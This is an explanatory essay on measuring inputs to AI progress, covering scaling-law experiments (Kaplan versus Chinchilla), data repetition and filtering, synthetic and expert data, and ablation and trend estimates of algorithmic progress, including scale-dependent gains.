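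## Testing whether a training run lacks data or compute

Estimates of σ for AI research are unreliable because nobody has varied researchers and chips independently. Training is easier to study. Before paying for a large run, a company can train dozens of small models, varying their size and the amount of training text, to learn whether a larger model or more text would help the large run more. Researchers call these scaling-law experiments.

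The compute a training run uses depends mostly on N, the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), and D, the number of tokens the model reads. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the compute is C ≈ 6ND. With a fixed compute budget, a company must use fewer tokens to train a larger model. It judges the result by the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text.

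To find the best split between model size and data, researchers train models of several sizes with the same amount of compute and plot the final loss against size. The smallest models have too few parameters to learn enough from their data, and the largest use up the compute before they have trained on enough data. The loss is therefore lowest at a size in between, which is the best size for that amount of compute. The researchers repeat this with larger amounts of compute and extrapolate the trend to a run so large that they can afford it only once.

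They can also fit a single formula to all the runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from training on too few tokens. Adding 1% more parameters removes about α percent of the second term, and adding 1% more tokens removes about β percent of the third. Either change takes 1% more compute, so the next unit of compute should go to whichever reduces the loss more.

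When α and β are equal, this formula is equivalent to a CES function with elasticity of substitution σ = 1/(1 + α). Estimates of α and β are near 0.35, which makes σ about 0.74. Because σ is below 1, parameters and tokens are complements.

### Two rules for the same budget

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI ran the first influential version of this experiment in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute. By this rule, a company with ten times the compute should make its model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. The rule helped set the size of GPT-3. By 2022, most of the largest models had been trained on about 300 billion tokens, whether they had 175 billion or 530 billion parameters.

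In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment at DeepMind with more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. They analyzed the runs in three ways and found that the best model size grows as compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46. Model size and the amount of training text should therefore grow at roughly the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter.

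The two rules give very different model sizes for a budget of 5.88 × 10^23 operations. Under the 20-token rule, a model with N parameters reads 20N tokens, so the compute is C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². That gives N = √(C/120), or 70 billion parameters, and 1.4 trillion tokens. Kaplan's group gives its rule in petaflop-days, units of 8.64 × 10^19 operations, and counts only the minimum compute, which is half of what a run uses at the recommended batch size. The budget is 6,806 petaflop-days, so N = 1.3 billion × 3,403^0.73, or about 490 billion parameters, which leaves enough compute for about 200 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from that period, had 530 billion parameters and read 270 billion tokens.

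The fitted formula shows which input each run lacks. The table uses the constants that *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) takes from a refit of the DeepMind data. Excess loss is the loss above E.

| Allocation of the same budget | Parameters | Tokens | Excess loss | Cut in excess loss from 1% more parameters | Cut from 1% more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
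| Kaplan's rule | 490 billion | 0.2 trillion | 0.195 | 0.07% | 0.29% |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| 2,000 tokens per parameter | 7 billion | 14 trillion | 0.214 | 0.30% | 0.06% |

Under Kaplan's rule, 1% more text lowers the loss about four times as much as 1% more parameters. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the two lower it equally, as they should when the split between text and parameters minimizes loss for a given amount of compute.

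The formula was bound to favor DeepMind's rule because its constants come from DeepMind's own runs. Training a model that followed the rule was a better test. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's experiments implied that the best model for the same compute budget had 40 to 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the subjects. On BIG-bench, another large collection of tasks, it scored 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%.

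The largest budget in the valley experiments was about a 190th of Chinchilla's, so the prediction held far outside the range that produced it. Neither the thought experiments about scarcity nor the cost shares have been confirmed by a comparable test. But this test compared only one pair of large runs, and Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters) and a slightly different mix of text than the 280-billion-parameter model. DeepMind trained no model of 40 or 100 billion parameters on the same budget, so the result shows that 280 billion was too many, but not that 70 billion was best.

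It is also weak evidence about whether the world is short of text. None of DeepMind's trial runs used the full training corpus even once. Gopher lacked data only in the sense that DeepMind had used the compute for more parameters instead of more text, and there was plenty of unused text to correct the mistake.

### How the first rule went wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and Kaplan's group had lowered it over the same long period for every run, however little text the run read. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with more than 900 runs. They first reproduced Kaplan's result, with an exponent of 0.84 on one dataset, and then corrected one thing at a time:

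| Correction, added to those above | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The learning-rate schedule hardly mattered, and the last step reached DeepMind's exponent without any decay. The warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate rises, mattered much more. It was the same length for every model, so small models had to train on more text than was otherwise best to get past it. This made the amount of text needed appear to grow slowly with compute.

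Pearce and Song found another cause of the same error. Kaplan's group had left the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers, out of its parameter counts. Embeddings are a large part of a tiny model and a negligible part of a huge one. When Pearce and Song simulated DeepMind's formula at Kaplan's model sizes and also left out the embeddings, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. Both explanations involve choices that distort the results for small models more than for large ones, which changes the slope of the line that researchers extend to frontier models.

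A tight fit does not rule out this error. Porian's reproduction of the wrong rule fitted a straight line with an R² of 0.999. Kaplan and colleagues got similar exponents from their best runs (0.73) and from a fitted formula (0.71), but both estimates relied on the same runs.

Trials must also vary the ratio of text to parameters. If every trial uses 20 tokens per parameter, model size and the amount of text always change together, and the results can't show which of them lowered the loss. Economists have the same problem estimating σ when prices and technology change together. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted formulas to runs at a single ratio and used them to predict runs at other ratios. The average R² was 0.78 for Chinchilla's formula and 0.50 for Kaplan's. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, questions the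 Chinchilla formula's published constants and their very narrow margins of error. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with Kaplan's way of linking size and text, which gives smaller errors in most tests.

### Why companies now follow neither rule

The 20-token rule gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a company also pays to run the model afterwards, and smaller models cost less per token. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) added the cost of running the model to the formula and found that a company expecting about a billion requests should train a smaller model on more text than the rule suggests. They trained 47 models and saw quality still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter.

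*Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, revised in 2024) reports that Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, nearly 100 times the rule's ratio. The 70-billion-parameter version was trained on about ten times the ratio. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an analysis on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, puts frontier models at up to 100 times the ratio, partly because reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained on its scores, also requires running the model many times.

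The last row of the table shows such a run. Judged by training loss, the model has far too few parameters, since 1% more of them would help five times as much as 1% more text. The imbalance is probably larger, because Sardana and colleagues found that formulas fitted at ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimate the benefit of extra tokens at extreme ratios. The company accepts this because the 7-billion-parameter model costs about a tenth as much to run as the 70-billion one. Someone who knew only the model's ratio of tokens to parameters and the 20-token rule would conclude that the company had made the opposite of Gopher's mistake.

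Overtraining also makes text run out sooner. For the same compute, a model trained at 100 times the rule's ratio of tokens to parameters uses ten times as many tokens.

### Reading the same text again

A company that runs short of text can let the model read it more than once. Researchers call each pass an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, kept compute fixed and replaced fresh text with repeats. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that read 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion tokens once. They fitted this formula for the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful:

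D′ = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

Training for four epochs on the same text is equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and 16 epochs are equivalent to one pass over 10.5 times as much. No number of repeats can be worth more than 16 times the original text. A fourfold shortage of text therefore hardly matters, and extra compute can cover a tenfold one. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that training sets have grown about 2.4-fold a year, so training for four epochs puts off a shortage by about a year and a half.

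*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of repeated tokens directly by comparing repeated-data runs with a single-pass run at every model size. In a second epoch, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five epochs in runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten in runs with 300, so overtrained models can tolerate more repetition. But with a fixed corpus, the best number of epochs fell as models grew, from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion.

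Their results also show a real shortage of data. With 500 million unique tokens, the predicted loss stops falling at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Beyond that, extra compute raises the loss however the company splits it between size and epochs. The elasticity to compute is zero or worse, and only new text would help.

It is uncertain how much compute a model can use on the same text before it stops improving. By my arithmetic, Chai and Xiong's model stops improving at roughly 40 times the compute of the best single-pass run on the same text. In the earlier experiments, with 100 million unique tokens, the loss was lowest at about 7,000 times. The two groups used different text and optimizers, and neither repeated text at the scale of a frontier run. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check did worse than a single pass over the same text, and Muennighoff's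 formula can't describe a run that gets worse with repetition. Replaying the text one block at a time did much worse than spreading the repeats out.

### Better text for the same compute

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, measured how much the choice of training text matters when nothing else changes. They collected 240 trillion tokens from the web and gave every participant the same training code, model sizes and number of training tokens. For models with 7 billion parameters trained on 280 billion tokens, changing the filter used to select the text raised the MMLU score from 35% to 44%. The best filter was a simple classifier based on pairs of words, and human judgments of quality were of little use.

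DataComp-LM used its final dataset to train a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 64% on MMLU. Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times the compute. Good data selection can therefore replace several times as much compute, at least for models of this size and on this kind of test.

Strict selection uses up text, though. The final dataset kept 3.8 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens, or less than 2%. If equally strict selection left the same fraction of the whole indexed web, which Villalobos and colleagues put at 510 trillion tokens, only about 8 trillion would remain. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion. A company that selects strictly therefore runs out of text sooner than one that uses everything. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* suggests that large models need less selection, because they have spare capacity and lose more from repeating a small corpus than from training on some low-quality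 text. If so, quality matters most in small runs and quantity in large ones, but experiments on 7-billion-parameter models can't show at what scale that changes.

The experiment also bears on whether small trials can guide large runs, a question that divided the researchers Forethought interviewed. Li and colleagues ranked ten datasets using models of several sizes. Scores from the 7-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.84 with scores from models of about 400 million parameters, and 0.98 with scores from 3-billion-parameter models. The smallest runs took 26 hours on one H100 chip, and the 7-billion runs took 3,700. So for testing a data filter, an experiment that uses about 1/140 of the compute of the real run is quite informative.

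### Did the text run out?

*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) states that data is the limit because the web grows roughly linearly while compute grows exponentially. This is correct in the long run if the value of a token stays fixed. But repetition and filtering both change that value, and the argument doesn't establish when data would become the limit.

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) forecast that AI developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. The revised paper moved the first date later, after researchers found that training on the same text more than once worked. They had also found that well-filtered web text could work better than carefully chosen sources, so much more of the web counted as high-quality. The revision forecast that a single training run would use the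 whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. Epoch AI's summary of the revision, *Will we run out of data?*, put the stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The first forecast's date for running out of good text has passed, yet Anthropic's progress sped up in 2026. This shows that a shortage of text has not held the leaders back, but not that text is plentiful, since much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning.

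The second forecast is still unresolved. If training sets grew 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024, they would reach about 86 trillion in 2026, which is under a third of the central estimate of the stock but close to the bottom of its range. Companies now rarely publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders can't check.

Overtraining uses up the available text at a lower level of compute. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, 100 times the 20-token ratio, a run of 2.7 × 10^26 operations would need all 300 trillion tokens, a figure that already allows for repeating the good text several times. That is about five times the compute Villalobos and colleagues give for GPT-4, and the largest runs have grown four- to fivefold a year since that model's release in 2023. So the largest models are far less overtrained than that, or much of their compute goes to reinforcement learning,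 or their developers are adding text from somewhere else. More than one of these explanations may be true, and the last probably is to some degree, because AI companies widely use synthetic data.

### Tasks, experts and answers that can be checked

Synthetic text is plentiful, but it is hard to tell which of it is worth learning from. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Villalobos and colleagues surveyed the evidence and found that models trained repeatedly on their own output can drift toward uniform and unrealistic text, and that synthetic data worked best where a computer can check the answer. This evidence suggests that the scarce input is verification. A company with a reliable checker can use compute to produce training data instead of paying people for it.

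*Pretraining progress is mostly data* left synthetic data out of its experiments but suggests a useful test, which is whether adding synthetic text to a small, good corpus works better than repeating the corpus. Chai and Xiong have already measured how much repetition helps. Synthetic text relieves a data shortage only if it helps more than repetition at equal compute, including the compute used to generate it.

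Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), put the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI at about $1 billion each, most of it from the large AI companies. The AI companies pay for questions and worked answers from doctors and people with PhDs, and for reinforcement learning environments, such as exact copies of the Airbnb and Amazon websites, where AI agents can practice. Millidge guessed that this spending was growing three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as spending on compute.

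The two suppliers' $2 billion is spread over all their customers, while OpenAI alone spent $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024. By the cost-share rule, expert data is therefore modestly important, though a cost share can't reveal a shortage. It is plausible that reinforcement-learning tasks have become the scarce kind of data, but the evidence for this is what companies buy and what insiders say.

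The valley experiment could be adapted to test whether the number of distinct tasks constrains reinforcement learning. A company would fix the compute and vary the number of tasks, so that a run with fewer tasks makes more attempts at each. Repeated attempts would correspond to epochs. If a model learned as much from a thousand tasks with a hundred attempts each as from a hundred thousand tasks with one attempt each, the number of tasks would not be the constraint.

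### Whether algorithmic progress is data progress

Millidge argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress came from better data. He points out that Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs vastly better. He attributes the improvement to a larger training dataset that is much closer to the tasks benchmarks measure. He admits that his argument rests on experience, and he proposed testing it by training models on each combination of old and new recipes and old and new data, with compute held fixed.

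*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports almost exactly this experiment on small models. They were trained using recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10^19 operations per run, and scored on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Using the newest data cut the compute needed to reach the 2019 performance level by a factor of 12, and using the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

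Those two gains would multiply to 44x if they were independent. But upgrading both together improved efficiency by 1.57x a year, or only 15x over the six years, so data's share of the progress depends on which upgrade comes first. If the data comes first, it contributes 12x and the recipe adds a further 1.25x, so data accounts for about 92% of progress on a logarithmic scale. If the recipe comes first, data adds 4x and accounts for 52%. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* handled the same problem in image recognition with Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every possible order. Averaging the two orders here gives data about 72%.

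That supports Millidge for small models, with some qualifications. The benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in English, which favors the filtering used to build the newest text datasets. Many improvements to training recipes have benefits that depend on scale, or make large runs possible by keeping them stable, and a run of 10^19 operations is too small to show either benefit. Studies that measure algorithmic progress by loss on a given body of text also miss most of the gains in task performance that come from better data. One such study removed improvements to architecture and training one at a time. Alex Fogelson, a coauthor, has said that the study does not claim data must explain the remaining progress.

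Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to more than 200 language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). According to Cunningham and colleagues, Ho's team argues that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that it lets models learn more from each token, so a shortage of data is unlikely to stop progress. This view and Millidge's are hard to tell apart in the loss formula, even though they sound like opposites, because a filter that picks better tokens and an algorithm that learns more from each token both shrink the data term.

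Filtering draws on a finite stock of text, and most of the collections in the 2019–2025 experiment are selections from the same web crawl. An algorithm that learns more from each token works on any text, including text not yet written. To tell the two effects apart, researchers could run the old and new recipes on the same corpus, cut to a tenth and then a hundredth of its size. If the new recipes mainly save data, their lead should widen as the corpus shrinks.

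## Removing algorithmic improvements one at a time

The experiment with training recipes from 2019 to 2025 swapped whole recipes, so it can't show which parts of a recipe mattered. Ablations can show this by reverting one component at a time. To compare the resulting loss in performance with the effects of other inputs, researchers express it as an amount of compute.

### Expressing an improvement as compute

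Suppose a modern recipe reaches a target loss with 10 units of compute. Researchers revert one component and retrain with increasing amounts of compute until the model reaches the same loss. If that takes 15 units, the component has a compute-equivalent gain of 15/10, or 1.5. For this target loss, the improvement has the same effect as 50% more compute.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured such gains on a transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, with 3.6 million parameters. They compared all versions at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach:

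| Change from older to newer form | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing values before each layer instead of after it | 1.87x |
| Optimizer: AdamW instead of plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67x |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of token positions | 1.44x |
| Activation function: SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17x |
| A simpler form of normalization (RMSNorm) | 1.09x |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05x |

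None of these gains reaches 2x. But a loss of 5.3 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 200, so the test used a model far from the frontier.

A fair ablation also requires retuning the system after each change. Otherwise it measures how badly the old component works with settings chosen for the new one. Gundlach and colleagues tried at least three learning rates for each version, but they could barely train a transformer with SGD on batches of more than 128 sequences. Other researchers have since found settings that make SGD nearly as good as newer optimizers. Old components rarely get as much tuning as new ones, so ablations tend to overstate the gains from the new ones.

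Counting arithmetic operations leaves out the gains from FlashAttention, which computes the same result in less time, and from changes that keep long runs stable. The omission may be small, since Gundlach found in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that savings in operations track savings in time well and that other software gains are relatively minor.

### Why the gains don't multiply

Suppose that a modern system contains two improvements, X and Y, and that researchers measure how much compute each version needs to reach the same loss:

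| Version | Compute needed |
|---|---|
| Both improvements | 10 |
| Without X | 20 |
| Without Y | 30 |
| Without either | 40 |

Removing X alone doubles the compute needed and removing Y alone triples it, but removing both multiplies it by 4, not 6. If the researchers remove X first, the compute rises from 10 to 20, and removing Y then raises it to 40, so each improvement accounts for half of the progress on a logarithmic scale. If they remove Y first, the compute rises 3x and then 1.33x, so Y accounts for 79%. Shapley values average the two orders and give Y 65% and X 35%.

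Removing one improvement at a time correctly measures what the company would lose today by giving up that improvement, but not how much each one contributed to the 4x.

Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern. Reverting four components together lost a gain of 1.33x, while their separate gains multiply to 3.55x. Including the earlier change of architecture, the combined gain was 7.9x, against a predicted 21.7x. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably do worse than it did in a Model T. The size of the discrepancy is uncertain, because the 1.33x comes from lines fitted to many runs, and comparing individual runs gives 2.7x.

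To divide the total anyway, they shrink all the separate gains by the same proportion on a logarithmic scale, which turns the 1.87x for earlier normalization into about 1.15x. This assumes that every ablation overstates its component's gain to the same degree. Testing all 16 combinations of the four components would allow a proper average, but ten components would have 1,024 combinations. At a minimum, researchers should train one version with everything reverted, because multiplying the gains from separate ablations can give a total that is wrong by a factor of two or three.

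### Estimating the split from a trend

*Algorithmic progress in language models* divides progress between compute and algorithms without removing any improvements. Ho's team fitted the Chinchilla loss formula to 231 models, but multiplied the parameter and token counts by a constant factor for each year of algorithmic progress, as if newer models were larger and trained on more text than they were. The factor that best fits the data gives the rate of algorithmic progress.

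By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. It therefore fell 2.7-fold each year, which people usually round to threefold. From 2014 to 2023, the total reduction was about 22,000-fold. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute grew 22 billion-fold, and actual compute accounted for 58% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

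The team also used Shapley values to ask how much each factor improved the models' predictions of text. The answer depends on which two models they compared:

| Older and newer model | Share due to more parameters and data | Share due to better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| Early transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |

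Ho and colleagues credit scaling with 60% to 95% of the improvement. This is higher than 58% partly because it measures the quality of predictions instead of effective compute.

The method's weak point is that compute and algorithms improved together, so a statistical model can separate them only by making assumptions, such as that all companies had equally good algorithms at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could throw the rate off by a large factor. The method also counts better training text as better algorithms, and no model in the data showed a saving close to 22,000x.

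Another assumption is that an algorithm saves the same fraction of compute in small runs and large ones. Ho's team also tested versions of their model that dropped this assumption and let newer algorithms change how steeply the loss falls. These versions fitted almost as well, explaining 88% to 91% of the variation in models left out of the fit, against 91% for the main version, so the team couldn't tell from the data whether the assumption holds.

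Later trend estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts different benchmarks on a common scale, found faster algorithmic progress than earlier work but called the results broadly consistent. Ho himself, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, guessed about 10x a year for all of training, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x. He found this rate strange because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models' designs are not that different.

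*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates in which the required compute halves every six to eight months. Their agreement on how fast the required compute fell doesn't establish why it fell.

### Gains that grow with compute

The tested changes cut the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3 by a factor of 7.9 relative to the LSTM, the design most language models used before the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues add published estimates for changes that are hard to test in small models: 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, 3x for better datasets, and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. That brings the total to 76x, about 290 times smaller than Ho's 22,000x.

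They looked for the missing factor by training each design at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. The final runs took three days on eight V100 chips. For each design they fitted a curve to the best results, with C as the number of operations:

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067

Transformer with older components: loss = 1.9 + 74.9/C^0.089

Modern transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2/C^0.093

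The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the improvements made since 2017 save about the same factor of compute at any scale. The LSTM has a clearly smaller exponent, so it falls further behind as compute grows. The modern transformer needed 7.9x less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29x less to reach 4.4. At the compute levels of 2017, the curves imply a 77x saving.

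Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the level they take for 2023, gives this account of progress since the LSTM:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 100% |

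The first two changes are scale-dependent improvements and make up 88% of the total. Gundlach's total of 3,360x explains 81% of Ho's 22,000x on a logarithmic scale, leaving a factor of 6.5 unexplained. This slightly overstates the share explained, because Gundlach's total covers 2012 to 2023 and Ho's covers only 2014 to 2023. Extending Ho's rate to the longer period would give about 54,000x and leave a factor of 16 unexplained.

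The annual rates depend on scale in the same way. The total gain works out to 2.1x a year at the frontier, but at 10^16 operations it is only about 20x, or 1.3x a year. Cunningham and colleagues use somewhat higher figures, 2.5x and 1.5x, and Gundlach's later essay gives 1.6x a year for models of fixed size trained on fixed data.

All the frontier figures depend on a long extrapolation. Ho points out that the largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, at least five orders of magnitude below the frontier. If the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total becomes 485x or 35,860x respectively, even when the curves still match the measured losses at 10^16 operations. The first version of the paper gave a total of more than 20,000x, partly because it extrapolated to 2025. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary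 of that version, attributes 91% of the gains to the two scale-dependent changes. The conclusion that these changes account for most of the gains is therefore more reliable than the estimate of the total.

The extrapolation can be partly checked, but only up to 2017. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) calculated the transformer's gain from the paper that introduced it. A transformer matched the best earlier English-to-French translation system using 3.3 × 10^18 operations instead of 7.7 × 10^19, about 23 times fewer. A larger transformer matched another system with about 50 times fewer. A separate comparison on the same translation task found a gain of 61x. Gundlach's 77x is on the high side but close, considering that it came from much smaller models and a different task. Ho's statistical model, which assumes a nearly constant gain, gives the transformer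 only 7.2x, with an interval of 3.3x to 45.7x.

The gain from a scale-dependent improvement also depends on which design's compute budget is fixed, so anyone quoting a gain should state which one. By the fitted curves, an LSTM would need about 1,400 times as much compute to match a transformer (with older components) trained on 1.3 × 10^22 operations. If the LSTM is instead trained on 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the transformer can match it with about 1/230 as much compute. Gundlach's total uses the larger figure.

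The choice of baseline matters even more. Suppose companies train ever larger mixture-of-experts models and discover nothing new. Their algorithms appear to improve by about 63% a year when compared with the LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. The gain over an ordinary transformer stays at 2x, so measured progress against that baseline is zero.

Even the 2x estimate for mixture-of-experts may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that estimated gains of 7x at 10^22 operations and 20x at 10^20, and both found that the gain grows with compute. If the gain at 2023 compute was 7x, Gundlach's total would rise to about 11,800x, and scale-dependent changes would account for 97% of it.

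Sanderson and colleagues call an improvement compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little or even hurts at low compute but helps a lot at high compute. They put layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention in the first group and the transformer, mixture-of-experts designs and sparse attention in the second. In their own runs on small versions of GPT-2, the compute-independent changes together gave a 3.5x gain. The compute-dependent changes made the smaller models worse and left the larger ones roughly level with the baseline. These results fit the classification, but none of the models was large enough for a compute-dependent change to help, so the evidence for large gains from such changes comes from other people's work.

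### Crossing old and new software with old and new hardware

Computer scientists in other fields have separated the effects of algorithms and hardware by running old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) did this with solvers, programs that decide whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. It ran solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 computer with 128 gigabytes of memory, and solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer with a 467-megahertz Pentium III and 1.5 gigabytes of memory. Each solver had 900 seconds per problem. The two groups solved similar numbers of problems, so twenty years of better algorithms helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware.

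The result depends on the choice of problems, as the paper acknowledges. The problems had to be easy enough for the old solvers and the old computer to have a chance of solving them, which excludes problems that only a new solver on a new machine could handle.

Speedup ratios can leave out gains on problems that older algorithms couldn't solve. Koch and colleagues, whose results Ho's team summarizes, compared solvers from about 2001 and 2020 for linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under constraints. Algorithms became 9 times faster for ordinary problems and 50 times faster for those that require whole-number answers, while hardware became about 20 times faster. The total speedups were therefore about 180x and 1,000x, of which algorithms account for 42% and 57% on a logarithmic scale. But the biggest change was in problems that older solvers couldn't finish at all. In a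 recent benchmark, 62% of the problems went from taking more than 24 hours to an average of 104 seconds. No speedup ratio can be calculated when the old program never finishes, and compute-equivalent gains are likewise undefined when the older algorithm stops improving before it reaches the target.

Chess suits this design because an old program on a fast computer can play a new one on a slow computer. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a coarser comparison by Katja Grace, who reviewed decades of progress in chess, go, SAT solving and other fields and found that gains from algorithms were about 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. She considered those figures optimistic, because people are more likely to study fields that progress quickly and are easy to measure.

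Ho's team also describes a small AI experiment that crosses new algorithms with old compute. Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network that recognized handwritten digits, kept its size, and updated its training methods. The error rate fell by 60%. The experiment doesn't measure how much more the new algorithms would gain from new compute.

A full experiment has all four combinations of old and new. Gundlach's curves can stand in for one. The numbers below are losses above the unavoidable 1.9, for an LSTM and a transformer with older components, and the second column relies on the long extrapolation:

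| | 10^17 operations | 10^22 operations |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2.88 | 1.33 |
| Transformer | 2.30 | 0.83 |

Upgrading both the algorithm and compute cuts this loss by a factor of 3.5. If the algorithm changes first, it cuts the loss from 2.88 to 2.30, which is 18% of the improvement on a logarithmic scale, and compute accounts for the other 82%. If compute changes first, the algorithm cuts the loss from 1.33 to 0.83, which is 38% of the improvement. The share depends on the order, as with X and Y, but here the two parts are the inputs that forecasters want to compare.

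Averaging over the orders gives algorithms 28%. This is a reasonable convention for dividing credit for past progress, but we can't use it to predict what will happen if one input stops growing. A company with no additional compute could only have gone from 2.88 to 2.30.

### What would be left if compute stopped growing

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem with made-up numbers. Suppose that a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A company discovers it in 2020, when its runs use 10^22 operations, and later scales up to 10^25. Measured then, the discovery looks like a 4x gain. If compute had stopped growing in 2020, the gain would have been much smaller. (Davidson uses 1.1x, while a smooth curve through his two points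 gives 1.8x at 10^22.)

Forecasts of whether AI could keep accelerating its own development on a fixed stock of chips depend on the return to research. Forecasters estimate this return by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If part of the measured efficiency growth came from larger training runs, the estimate is too high for a world where the runs stop growing.

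Davidson thinks the error is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months. In his example, a company trains one model in 2025 on 10^25 operations and another in 2026 on 3 × 10^25. It calculates that its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, a gain of 3.3x. To remove the effect of scale, it should also fill in the missing cell of a crossing experiment by training a model with the 2026 algorithms on only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 algorithms need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match this smaller model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5x.

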